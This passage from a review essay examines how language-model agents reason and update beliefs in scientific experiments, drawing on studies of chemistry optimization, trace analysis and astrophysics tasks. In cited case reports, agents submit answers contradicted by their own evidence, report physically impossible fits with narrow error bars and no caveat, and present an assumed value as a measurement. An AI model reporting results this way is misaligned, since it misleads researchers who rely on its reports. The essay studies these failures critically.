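The best system used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the genes for the first three rounds and then switched to AssayFormer, a small neural network that Edwards and colleagues had trained on 1,349 earlier screens to use results. The combination scored 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for AssayFormer alone. Gemini found hits quickly in the early rounds and then slowed down, while AssayFormer started lower and kept improving. This supports Gupta and colleagues' hybrid approach of using a language model for its knowledge and another method to update on the data.

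### Taking away the names

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues changed the agent's prior knowledge instead of its results. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets. The tasks were to optimize two chemical reactions, two proteins, a set of short peptides, a metal catalyst and a material for solar cells. Each search had ten batches of 3 to 10 experiments.

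The prompts came in three versions. The default version gave each option's real name and properties such as size and charge. The alias version kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The blind version removed all scientific content and asked the agent to find the best combination of, for example, a car, an animal and a tree. The measured values behind the options were the same in all three versions.

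On a dataset of perovskites, a family of crystals, every model given the real names picked one of the three best of 192 candidates in its first batch, before seeing any results. This ability disappeared when aliases replaced the names. The models had evidently memorized the answer, though in an ordinary benchmark their picks would have looked like excellent optimization. Akke and colleagues therefore left this dataset out of their main results.

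On the seven remaining datasets, prior knowledge gave an average benefit equal to about one batch of experiments. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so the average benefit could be zero. The models often scored about the same with aliases as with real names, which suggests that they worked from the chemical properties rather than from memory of particular compounds. The evidence is weaker for the proteins and peptides because the alias version still used the real names of the amino acids.

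No version of the agents decisively beat the average of the statistical methods across all the datasets. The agents beat the best statistical method on the peptides and the solar-cell material but fell short of it on others. As in the cosmology test, only the statistical methods had to start from random experiments.

Prior knowledge sometimes did harm. In one reaction, the best ligand, the molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and tunes it, is the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 used it in only 5.6% of its experiments when it knew the names, compared with 48.5% in the blind version. When it knew the names, it mostly used XPhos, which appears far more often in the literature. GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as worth exploring in its reasoning, but then chose something else.

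### A test of how beliefs change

Akke and colleagues also looked at how the agents revised their beliefs, using the fact that a rational agent's upward and downward revisions should cancel on average. If a chemist is 30% sure that a ligand is the best and expects tomorrow's experiment to raise that to 40%, the chemist already has reason to be 40% sure today. The experiment may still change the belief a lot in either direction.

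This gives a test that does not require knowing the right answer. Suppose an agent is often 60% sure of an option after one good result, and a round later those same beliefs average 45%. The drop is predictable, so the agent was giving too much weight to single results. If the beliefs instead rose to 75% on average whatever the results were, the agent would be reinforcing its earlier belief instead of learning from the results.

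He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a number by fitting a straight line:

change in belief = M × current belief + constant.

A rational agent has M = 0. When M is positive, favoured options tend to gain further support, which the paper calls entrenchment. When M is negative, favoured options tend to lose support, a sign of overreaction.

Akke and colleagues add a second measure, which compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. If pᵢ is the belief that option i is the best, uncertainty is 1 − Σpᵢ², and the movement in each round is the sum of the squared changes in pᵢ. For a rational agent, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average. If an agent moves from 50–50 between two ligands to 90–10, the movement is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and uncertainty also falls by 0.32, from 0.50 to 0.18. If it then swings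 back to 50–50, total movement is 0.64, but uncertainty has returned to 0.50. An agent that often swings back like this is overreacting.

An agent's beliefs are not directly visible, so another model, GPT-5-mini, read each reasoning trace and estimated them. Errors in these estimates create a bias. If GPT-5-mini happens to read a steady 40% belief as 50% in one round and as 40% in the next, the belief appears to have fallen. Even a perfectly rational agent would then seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues correct for this by predicting each change from the belief one round earlier, whose reading error should be unrelated to the later ones:

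M = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁),

where bₜ is the belief in round t and Δbₜ is the change that follows it. For a simulated rational agent with added reading errors, the original method gave an M of −0.035 and the corrected one gave 0.002.

Even with the correction, all five models overreacted to data, with or without real names. The largest revision came after the first batch and was about three times the average of later revisions. An agent with no data has the most to learn, so a large first revision can be rational. But the beliefs then tended to move back, which indicates overreaction.

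The correction only removes random reading errors. If GPT-5-mini regularly reads a mild preference as near certainty, later readings will tend to fall back, and the agent will look as if it overreacts. Akke and colleagues found that the estimated beliefs were overconfident, but could not tell whether the judge or the agents were responsible. They got the same result when they estimated beliefs from the agents' choices. However, an agent that planned from the start to test one ligand first and another second can look as if its beliefs changed.

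He and colleagues had found the opposite fault, entrenchment, when models such as GPT-4o reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and the merits of academic papers. Reading errors can't explain that result, because they push the measure towards overreaction. But their models mostly argued with themselves or with a copy, whereas an experimental agent receives new measurements in every round. The same model could well show entrenchment in an argument and still overreact to a single yield.

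### Meaning to explore and staying close to home

Every search has to balance exploiting promising options against exploring uncertain ones. The agents in Akke and colleagues' study mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. They usually acted on their exploratory ideas, 94% of which named at least one option that appeared in the next batch.

Yet the reasoning models chose experiments close to those they had already run, measured by the number of components that differ. For example, a reaction with a new temperature but the same ligand, base, solvent and concentration differs from an earlier one in one of five components. Only one statistical method stayed closer to its past experiments, and it makes a single random change to the best candidate so far. When a model's reasoning put more emphasis on exploring, its next batch was no more novel than usual.

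The agents may have been changing one factor at a time, as many careful experimenters do. Trying a new ligand with everything else fixed counts as exploration in the agent's reasoning but adds little coverage of the possible combinations.

Akke and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **An instruction to explore.** They added a sentence telling the agent to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty. It made no significant difference to how novel the choices were.
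- **A statistical tool.** The agent could consult the same kind of model that the classical methods used, with its predictions and uncertainties. This closed about half the gap to methods that seek out uncertainty, but did not reliably improve scores.
- **The tool without the history.** They also removed the list of past experiments from the prompt, so that the agent could learn from them only through the tool. Its choices became about as exploratory as Thompson sampling, a classical method that draws one plausible version of the unknown function and picks the best point on it.

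The last remedy also disabled a filter that let the agent exclude candidates from the tool's suggestions. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, removing the history had a much larger effect than disabling the filter. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models are "context-sticky", meaning they cluster their choices around whatever candidates are in the prompt.

They also call the models' inability to find uncertain, informative candidates the greatest limitation on performance, but their results do not support this claim. Removing the history made the agents explore more but did not measurably change their scores. With only 30 to 100 experiments, staying near a good result may be a reasonable strategy. Exploration should matter more in longer searches, or where the best candidate looks nothing like the early successes.

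### Do agents ignore results or overreact to them?

Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models are insensitive to results, while Akke and colleagues concluded that the models overreact to them. The studies used different models, batch sizes, datasets and measures, and differed in whether the models reasoned at length before answering.

Akke and colleagues suggest that context-stickiness explains both findings. Shuffling changes the results in the prompt but not the genes, so an agent that clusters around those genes would search in much the same places. They did not run a shuffle test, and the explanation fits poorly with Wainrib and colleagues' experiment. Shuffling cut Sonnet 4.6's hits by more than a third in that experiment, yet Sonnet 4.6 is one of the five models that Akke and colleagues found to be context-sticky.

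Newer models are a better-supported explanation. The strongest model in Gupta and colleagues' shuffle test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Sonnet 4.6 and all five models that Edwards and colleagues tested in both conditions used results, though sometimes only a little. Wainrib and colleagues' comparison of Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 is the only direct test of this, and it is harder to interpret because the older model tended to name unavailable genes.

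Batch size alone cannot be the reason, because the agents in both Wainrib and colleagues' and Edwards and colleagues' tests chose 100 genes at a time and still benefited from results. Large batches might still reduce the benefit, since an agent that must name 128 genes at once may fill the list from memory, while one that picks five experiments can respond to each result. None of the four studies varied batch size with everything else fixed.

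The role of reasoning is also unclear. Akke and colleagues found similar scores with reasoning on and off, though the models' choices stayed even closer to past experiments when they reasoned. However, they estimated stated beliefs only for models that reasoned, and nobody compared true with shuffled results both with and without reasoning.

The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement. Counting hits shows whether results help the agent, while the belief test checks for revising beliefs more than the evidence justifies. An agent could abandon a good ligand after one bad yield, return to it after the next, and end up with no more hits than an agent that had ignored both results. But overreaction doesn't fully explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result, because an agent that overreacts should also pursue false hits and lose some real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost no real hits,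 so it probably did ignore most of its results.

The belief test is also limited because it measures only how an agent responds to the data it collects, not how it chooses that data. GPT-5.4 rarely tried CgMe-PPh, so it rarely saw evidence that could change its beliefs. Its prior knowledge could still hold it back even if it overreacted to every result it received.

The cheapest useful experiment would be to repeat Gupta and colleagues' shuffle test with a current model on their original datasets. Wainrib and colleagues paid about $1.50 per search with Sonnet 4.6. At that price, five runs on each of five datasets, with both true and shuffled results, would be 50 searches and cost about $75. If the newer model did worse with shuffled results, the datasets and batch size alone could not explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse with them.

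Settling whether agents overreact to results would take a more controlled experiment. A researcher could stop a search after two rounds, make many identical copies of it, and give some copies the true results of the latest batch, some shuffled results, and some no results. If the agent ignores results, its next batches should differ no more between these groups than within them. If it reacts, a statistical model given the same data could indicate how large the revision should have been, and later rounds would show whether the agent reversed its revision. Repeating the experiment with batches of 5 and 128, and with reasoning on and off, would separate explanations that existing studies mix together.

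Edwards and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AssayFormer at the fourth round of one screen. Of the next 100 genes it chose, 7 were hits when they withheld the earlier results and 11 were hits when they supplied them.

Researchers can also vary how much feedback the agent receives. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (November 2026), a study of protein experiments, a language model adjusts the settings of a program that predicts how well proteins will perform. One version of the model receives a full report on where the predictions go wrong, another only a single accuracy score, and a third the report without a list of permitted settings. Comparing the first two isolates the value of detailed feedback. Chen and colleagues could measure that value on only eight batteries.

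## Studies of how the agents reason

Altering an agent's information shows whether results affect its choices, but not how the agent gets from a result to its next choice. Researchers study this through the agent's reasoning traces. In an April 2026 paper, Ríos-García and colleagues analysed about 620 traces and concluded that current agents can carry out scientific procedures but do not reason scientifically, and that the way an agent works therefore cannot justify its findings.

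The study covers more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B across eight domains. In four domains, the agent mostly follows a known procedure, such as running a molecular dynamics simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. The fifth domain is planning the synthesis of a molecule. In the other three, the agent has to work out something unknown: which metal ions are in a solution, which molecule produced a set of spectra, or how a network of resistors is wired.

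Sonnet 4.5 did best overall. It solved every task that involved placing a molecule on a model of a surface, but at most 28% of the ion problems with 15 or more possible ions.

### From a trace to a graph

To compare traces, Ríos-García and colleagues turned each one into a graph of labelled points joined by arrows. Sonnet 4.5 first labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment or a commitment to an answer. It then drew arrows from each hypothesis to its tests, from each test to the evidence it produced, and from evidence to the judgments and hypotheses it informed. Other arrows showed contradictions or one hypothesis replacing another. Every label and arrow needed a supporting quotation from the trace.

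One short trace comes from Sonnet 4.5's attempt to identify a molecule from its spectra. In the type of spectrum it used, the size of a signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The end of the trace becomes this graph:

1. Hypothesis: the molecule is a certain isopropyl ester.
2. Test: simulate the spectrum of that ester.
3. Evidence: the simulated spectrum has a signal from six hydrogens where the measured one has a signal from three.
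4. Judgment: "So this isn't isopropyl ester." An arrow marked "contradicts" runs from here back to the hypothesis.
5. Commitment: the agent submits the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

The trace has no arrow from the first hypothesis to a new one, which would mark a revision, so it counts as a contradiction without repair. The agent's excuse is also weak. A simulation can misplace a signal slightly, but the six hydrogens follow directly from the structure of an isopropyl group.

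### How often the reasoning broke down

Ríos-García and colleagues searched the graphs for fixed patterns. The table gives the share of traces that contain each one.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Some claim never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
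| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The figures for each model are averages over domains, so they do not combine exactly into the first column. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent. Its text reports unused evidence at 88% for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and revision after contrary evidence at only 4% and 1%, respectively. The overall rates fit the table, so the text may describe an earlier round of labelling.

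Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% is the share of tasks in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. This share can be high even if the agent rarely neglects a result. For example, an agent that receives 20 results and has a 5% chance of neglecting each has a 64% chance of neglecting at least one.

Some of the unused evidence was probably not worth using. The labelling rules count every tool output as evidence, even a message confirming that the agent has saved a file. This may be why the rate is higher in domains with a known procedure (82%) than in those with an unknown answer (60%), even though agents succeed more often when the procedure is known. The rate is also highest for Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three models. Because the rate tends to rise with success, it is a doubtful measure of bad reasoning.

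The labelling could also miss real links. Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to leave out uncertain arrows, and each missing arrow can cause a used result to be counted as unused. It also received only 20 messages at a time, so it could not connect a result to a conclusion that came 20 or more messages later.

Leaving a claim untested can also be reasonable. In the paper's main example, Sonnet 4.5 inferred from one spectrum that a molecule probably contained an acetyl group, then requested a mass spectrum instead of testing that idea. Many chemists would do the same, because knowing the mass rules out a lot of candidates. It can also be reasonable for an agent never to change its belief, if its first hypothesis was right.

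Other failures are more clearly errors. In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed structures one after another without consulting the list. Contradictions that the agent never resolved, as in the isopropyl ester trace, appear in 23% of Sonnet 4.5's traces and 24% of GPT-4o's. These figures are lower than the headline rates but are better evidence of faulty reasoning.

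### Can the labels be trusted?

Three specialists reviewed the labels on 25 traces, accepting 95.7% of them and agreeing with one another 92.6% of the time. Because almost every verdict was "correct", high agreement was nearly guaranteed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.067, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The specialists therefore rarely picked out the same labels as wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that adjusts for the lopsided verdicts, which gives 0.853. Neither number is much evidence about whether Sonnet 4.5 missed any arrows, because the specialists seem to have judged only the ones it drew.

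Even perfect labels would describe only what the agent wrote. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted by Science News, compares a reasoning model to someone who makes straining noises over the phone and then reports ten crunches to a fitness trainer, who can't tell whether they were done. Similarly, a model may write plausible steps that play no part in its answer. An agent may also use a result without mentioning it. Gupta and colleagues' shuffle test avoids both problems because it measures the agent's choices instead of analyzing its text.

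Ríos-García and colleagues also did not give the tasks to any chemists, though they write that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task. A chemist's notes would surely contain some unused results and untested guesses too. Without a human baseline, it is hard to say whether revising a hypothesis in 26% of traces is unusually low.

### The model or the scaffold?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair these faults. Part of the argument is a statistical analysis of what predicts success. They first gave each model multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. They estimated the model's ability θ from

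P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They then predicted how often each agent would succeed from its two abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

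These shares depend on how much each factor varied in the study. The three models differ widely, while the two scaffolds run the same simple loop and differ mainly in how the model asks for a tool. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and an action as text, much as ChemCrow did, and in structured tool calling it uses the function-calling format of its API. Comparing two similar scaffolds cannot show that scaffolds in general hardly matter. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more advanced designs, such as separate planners or better memory.

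The scaffold also mattered a great deal for one of the models. Averaging the published scores over all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty level gives:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B went from almost complete failure to beating GPT-4o. It often broke the required output format, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for this. Their statistical model assumes the scaffold has the same effect on all three LLMs, so the 1.5% figure barely reflects a large effect on only one of them.

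This affects the trace analysis too, because all the graphs come from ReAct runs. The rates for GPT-OSS-120B therefore come from runs in which the model could barely operate its scaffold. Chen and colleagues' battery ablation also provides contrary evidence on scaffolds, since removing the agent's memory raised its error tenfold.

Two later studies suggest that a scaffold can change how an agent investigates. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compares an agent that plans its own work with one that must record how strongly it believes each hypothesis and tie every change to a piece of evidence. The planning agent moved from hypotheses to tests but never stated a belief and revised it, while the other agent did all of this. The recorded beliefs make the trace easier to audit, although the agent might not act on them.

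*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, could discover a hidden formula by setting its variables and reading the output. The models rarely succeeded on their own. They did significantly better with a scaffold that made them change one variable at a time and analyse each effect before proposing a formula. But the scaffold also reported whether each proposal was correct and allowed up to three cycles, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra tries.

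### Starting from a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues make a second argument against scaffolds. They gave agents part of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning, and repeated its tool calls so that the agents could continue from the same point. Some agents received only the first one or two steps, while others received all but the last one or two.

On the task of training a machine-learning model on materials data, giving the agent one or two early steps was enough to raise the success rate. On the ion, spectrum and synthesis problems, only giving it a nearly complete run helped. The researchers take this as a sign that even extreme help does not fix the agents' reasoning.

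A simpler explanation is that the first steps of a spectrum problem are usually requests for data, which the agent would have made anyway, while a nearly complete run contains most of the answer. If the hard part is a single idea in the middle, the early steps will not contain it, however well the agent reasons.

Nearly complete failed runs lowered success rates more. Agents that started from one succeeded at most 12% of the time on the spectrum and ion problems, but at least 40% of the time on the machine-learning task. This is good evidence that agents tend to stick with a mistaken line of reasoning already in the conversation. On the ion problems, though, repeating the earlier tests also uses up some of the limited sample, leaving the agent less to recover with.

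### The chance that every attempt succeeds

Consistent success matters to a laboratory that relies on an agent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ. On the ion and spectrum problems, this chance fell below 5% once k reached four to six.

The figures show that the agents were unreliable on these tasks, but the steepness of the decline adds little to that finding. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. For this experiment, the researchers also chose tasks that agents had solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which excludes any task an agent always solves. Even at 80%, the chance of six successes in a row is only 26%.

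If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or 97% for five attempts at p = 0.5. An unreliable agent can therefore be very useful if its user can recognize a right answer, but is otherwise of little use.

### A test with newer models

Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the three models, dates from September 2025. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, November 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with stronger models. It reports on ten, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

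The agent has to work out which of 20 known mechanisms governs each of 200 simulated catalytic reactions. It gets five rounds per reaction, and in each round it chooses the starting concentrations of the substrate, the product and the catalyst. The simulator then returns noisy measurements at six points in time, and a fitting program reports how well each mechanism explains all the data so far.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, beat Bayesian optimization and a fixed set of five well-spread experiments. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 graded 120 traces from each model, though neither graded its own. They scored four steps: updating beliefs, telling hypotheses apart, designing an experiment that would separate them, and predicting what each hypothesis implies. The stronger models did well on all four. Weaker models often managed the first two but were less reliable at designing experiments and making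 predictions. Independent grades from two researchers with chemistry expertise supported the prediction scores, but supported the experiment design scores less consistently.

These results suggest that the structure of reasoning differs between models, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues had argued that it is much the same in all models. Their own table also suggests a difference, since revision after contrary evidence rises from 13% for GPT-OSS-120B to 41% for Sonnet 4.5.

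The newer test is easier in important ways. The list of hypotheses is complete, and the fitting program compares them with the data so the agent doesn't have to. An answer counts as correct if the true mechanism fits the collected data best, so an agent could misread every result and still score well by choosing informative experiments. Bayesian optimization was also a weak baseline, because it had only three experiments left after its two starting points. A program that simulated all 20 mechanisms and picked the experiment most likely to distinguish them did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

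### Controlled experiments on crystals

Two other studies judge agents mainly by what their investigations find. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) worked with the drug company AstraZeneca to build a system for designing crystallization processes. Five agents running on GPT-4o analyse the request, plan the work, write the simulator calls, interpret the plots and report the findings, while an ordinary program runs the simulator. The system changes one process setting at a time and compares the result with the engineer's current process.

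The evaluation covers five tasks and 17 simulation results. Users judged that 94% of the system's simulator calls were appropriate, but that it made only 64% of the calls the tasks needed. The simulator confirmed 76% of the system's hypotheses, apparently 13 of 17, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 93%. Two senior specialists rated the full system 4.1 out of 5 for correctness and 4.2 for usefulness. Without the simulator, both ratings fell below 3.

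An agent that tests only safe predictions will have nearly all of them confirmed, so a high confirmation rate isn't necessarily a sign of good science. A failed prediction can also be more informative than a successful one.

In one task, an engineer wants crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. GPT-4o on its own suggested slower cooling, which sounds plausible. The full system compared cooling rates of 3.0 and 5.25 °C per hour, found that the faster one gave larger crystals, and recommended going above 5.25. Using the simulator therefore kept the system from making the same mistake. But the quoted answer mentions neither a run above 5.25 nor how close the crystals came to 50 micrometres, so the recommendation seems untested.

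### Discovering the laws of an unknown system

Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, gave GPT-5 Pro a more open-ended problem. Their agent, SciExplorer, experiments on a simulated physical system and must discover its governing equations. The agent can write code, draw plots and simulate its own candidate equations. Its instructions are to list many hypotheses, start with at least five varied experiments, and check after each result which hypotheses still fit.

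For most of the mechanical systems, they scored the proposed equation at 1,000 random combinations of position, speed and time, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the true values and their average).

The agent had five attempts at each mechanical system and found the right equation (a score of 1) at least once for all but two of them. It had six attempts at each problem in a set about waves and fields, and succeeded at least once on all but one.

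A typical successful run began with plots, from which the agent guessed the general form of the law. In one case it recognized an attractive force, located the centre of attraction, fitted a gravity law and checked that energy and angular momentum behaved as the law required. This approach is much closer to disciplined inquiry than most of what Ríos-García and colleagues describe, though Nägele and Marquardt did not count how often each step occurred.

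The agent sometimes committed early to one family of equations and did not reconsider when the fit was poor. It also overlooked obvious patterns in its own plots. It did worst on systems unlike any textbook example, such as a particle in an arbitrary force field, so it probably relied heavily on prior knowledge. In all six attempts at one grid of interacting quantum spins, it found the right structure but was wrong by a factor of two.

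Results here also depended on the model. On two test systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro never found the true equations, and the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano succeeded only once between them. GPT-5 Pro failed when it had no tools and was given plots of randomly chosen experiments, but this test removed both the tools and the choice of experiments, so it can't show which change caused the failure. Stronger models have since done well on related work, as GPT-6 Astra did in Weston and colleagues' heating experiments.

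### Does a result need a sound process behind it?

Ríos-García and colleagues appeal to the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, under which a correct answer counts as knowledge only if it is justified. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right does not know the time. An agent that ignores contrary evidence and happens to be right is in a similar position, and its success is little evidence that it will get the next problem right. Kevin Jablonka, one of the paper's authors, told Science News that in science you typically can't trust a result unless you also trust the process behind it.

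Nägele and Marquardt suggest comparing the agent's theory with new experimental data, which a researcher can do without knowing the true answer or reading the trace. They propose running several explorations and keeping the theory that does best. This fits a common view in the philosophy of science, which separates how someone arrives at an idea from how others test it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ríos-García and colleagues conclude only that the process that generated an agent's result cannot justify it. Something else, such as a new measurement, may still do so. Suppose an agent remembers a cooling rate of 0.085 for the coffee cup without looking at the readings. That value predicts 32.8 °C after 20 minutes. If a new reading agrees, the engineer has a good reason to use the value for that cup, whatever reasoning the agent wrote.

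However, an independent check supports only what it tests. The same reading would agree just as well if the agent had doubled both h and C. Frochte and Schmidt's agent built a motor model that passed tests on five unseen experiments even though the modeled motor delivered more energy than it took in. *Position* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the same problem in particle physics, where coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two others, the agents used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right but failed when conditions changed. But when five agents in the same study received a partly misleading hint, all five used their data to reject the false part.

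Keeping the best of many attempts also weakens a check, just as picking the best-scoring of many designs favours those that the simulator scores too highly. The final test therefore needs data that was not used to choose the theory. Agreement between attempts cannot replace such data, because attempts can share a mistake, as with the six identical errors about the quantum spins.

A track record can also justify trust. A laboratory relies on a sealed instrument because it has given correct readings on known samples, even if nobody there can explain its electronics. An agent could earn trust in the same way, but only for problems similar to those it has already solved. For example, SciExplorer's success with textbook laws is weak evidence of how it will do with an unfamiliar force.

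Examining the process is therefore most worthwhile when a new measurement is impossible or too expensive and the problem is unlike those the agent has solved before. The trace may not show what drove the answer, but a reader can still check its claims one by one. A chemist who read the isopropyl ester trace could reject the answer without another experiment, because the agent had written down the contradiction.

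## Case reports of plausible but wrong results

Many wrong answers are harder to detect than the one in the isopropyl ester trace, which contained an obvious contradiction. In a silent failure, the code runs and the output looks normal, but the answer is wrong. The simulator may be sound, unlike the one in the floating solar panel case, and the mistake may lie in how the agent used it.

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, give an example from molecular dynamics, where the simulation advances in tiny time steps. If a user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds and the agent uses 1, it wastes computation but gets a valid result. At 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes. At 3 femtoseconds, it finishes and the output looks reasonable, but the thermodynamics are wrong.

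A crash is less harmful than a silent error because the scaffold returns an error message and the agent can try again. After a silent error, the agent has to notice on its own that something is odd. *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, reports that the agents almost never traced an odd result to its cause when no error message appeared. This problem may become more prominent as models improve. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) found that weaker models mostly failed to write working code for quantum problems, and suggests that for stronger models the main difficulty is writing scientifically correct code.

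### Eighteen tasks in astrophysics

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source team of agents for cosmology, running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In 14 of the 18 tasks, the agent had to compute a curve with CAMB, the program used as a quick probe in the cosmology calibration test, and a reference program supplied the correct curve. Each trial's score was the accuracy of its input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of its curve, or zero if it produced no valid file. Each version attempted each task ten times.

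| Version | Trials with a valid file | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

GPT-4o-mini alone failed visibly in almost every trial. Without the documentation, CMBAgent failed visibly in only 38% of trials, but in another 47% it used roughly the right parameters and produced a wrong curve. About three-quarters of its valid files were silent failures of this kind.

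With the documentation, CMBAgent scored close to 1 on most tasks but only 0.09 and 0.02 on two of them. In most trials of the task where it scored 0.09, it left out an option called raw_cl. Without this option, CAMB multiplies each value of the spectrum by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, where a larger ℓ means a smaller angle on the sky. The output file still contains a smooth, ordinary-looking curve, but at ℓ = 1,000 its values are about 160,000 times too large, which is consistent with the error of about 100,000 times that Rawat and Flek report.

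A known-answer check would catch this error, because the agent would first have to reproduce a published spectrum. Particle physicists similarly test an analysis on artificial data with a known signal before they look at the real data. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) grades agents in this way, with the true values hidden from them, but grading agents doesn't show how many errors the check would prevent if it were required before real work.

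### A galaxy with an impossible halo

The other four tasks were research problems with published answers. CMBAgent had five trials at each, using a longer workflow with planning, criticism and retries. One task was to explain how fast gas and stars orbit at different distances from the centre of the galaxy NGC 3198. The visible matter has too little mass to account for the speeds, so astronomers add a halo of dark matter to their models. The halo is described by its total mass M and its concentration c, which measures how tightly the mass is packed towards the centre.

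One trial went wrong as follows:

1. The prompt asked for M and c without giving a plausible range for either. The agent did not warn that these data constrain the pair poorly.
2. Its fitting program settled on a mass of 10^12.90 suns and a concentration of 1.19. The published values are 10^11.97 and 6.8, so the mass was more than eight times too high. Rawat and Flek consider a concentration this low physically impossible.
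3. The agent reported both values with narrow margins of error and no caveat.
4. In the final figure, the total curve fitted the measured speeds acceptably.

The standard formula for the orbital speed v that a halo produces at distance r shows how such different haloes can look alike:

v² = (GM/r) × f(cr/R) / f(c), with f(x) = ln(1 + x) − x/(1 + x),

where G is the gravitational constant and R is the halo's outer radius. At 40 kiloparsecs from the centre, the published halo gives about 154 kilometres per second and the agent's about 143. Most of the agent's extra mass lies much farther out, where there are no measurements.

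The code or the plot probably contained a second error, which Rawat and Flek do not trace. The same formula gives only about 76 kilometres per second for the agent's halo at 10 kiloparsecs, roughly half the observed speed, so visible matter should dominate there. But they describe a figure in which dark matter dominates at every distance.

Repeating the fit would have revealed the problem, since the mass varied almost a thousandfold across the five trials. A rule outside the language model could also have rejected any concentration below 2. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a two-year roadmap published in July 2026, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues recommend enforcing physical constraints as hard limits. They only propose this, but Qu and colleagues tested a related idea in their wind study, where external checking software helped the agent get correct numbers on more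 tasks.

### Doubts about the grading

Rawat and Flek conclude that the agent never flagged the known problems in its results, but some of their judgements need correcting. In a task on exploding stars, the agent reported the expansion rate of the universe, H₀, as 69.99 ± 0.34. They call this an unauthorized addition, but the prompt they print includes a request for it.

The value more likely came from the data file than from the range the agent was allowed to search, 50 to 90, to which they also attribute it. The distances in the file had already been calculated with an assumed H₀ of 70, whereas the range alone would have given a margin of about ±11.5 instead of ±0.34. The agent still deserves criticism for presenting an assumption as a measurement.

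In another trial, the agent looked for the mass at which the relation between the mass and size of planets changes. It reported a logarithm of 4.94, which Rawat and Flek count as an inconsistent unit. If this is a natural logarithm, it corresponds to 140 Earth masses, which agrees with the published 127 ± 17, so the answer may have been right but badly labelled.

Case reports can show that a failure happens and, with enough detail, how it happens, but not how common it is in general. Rawat and Flek chose the research tasks to provoke failures and tested one system on a small, old model. Newer models make such mistakes too. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), which includes Claude Opus 4.8, found errors of method and physics in gravitational-wave analyses even when the code ran successfully.

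### A wrong formula that fits

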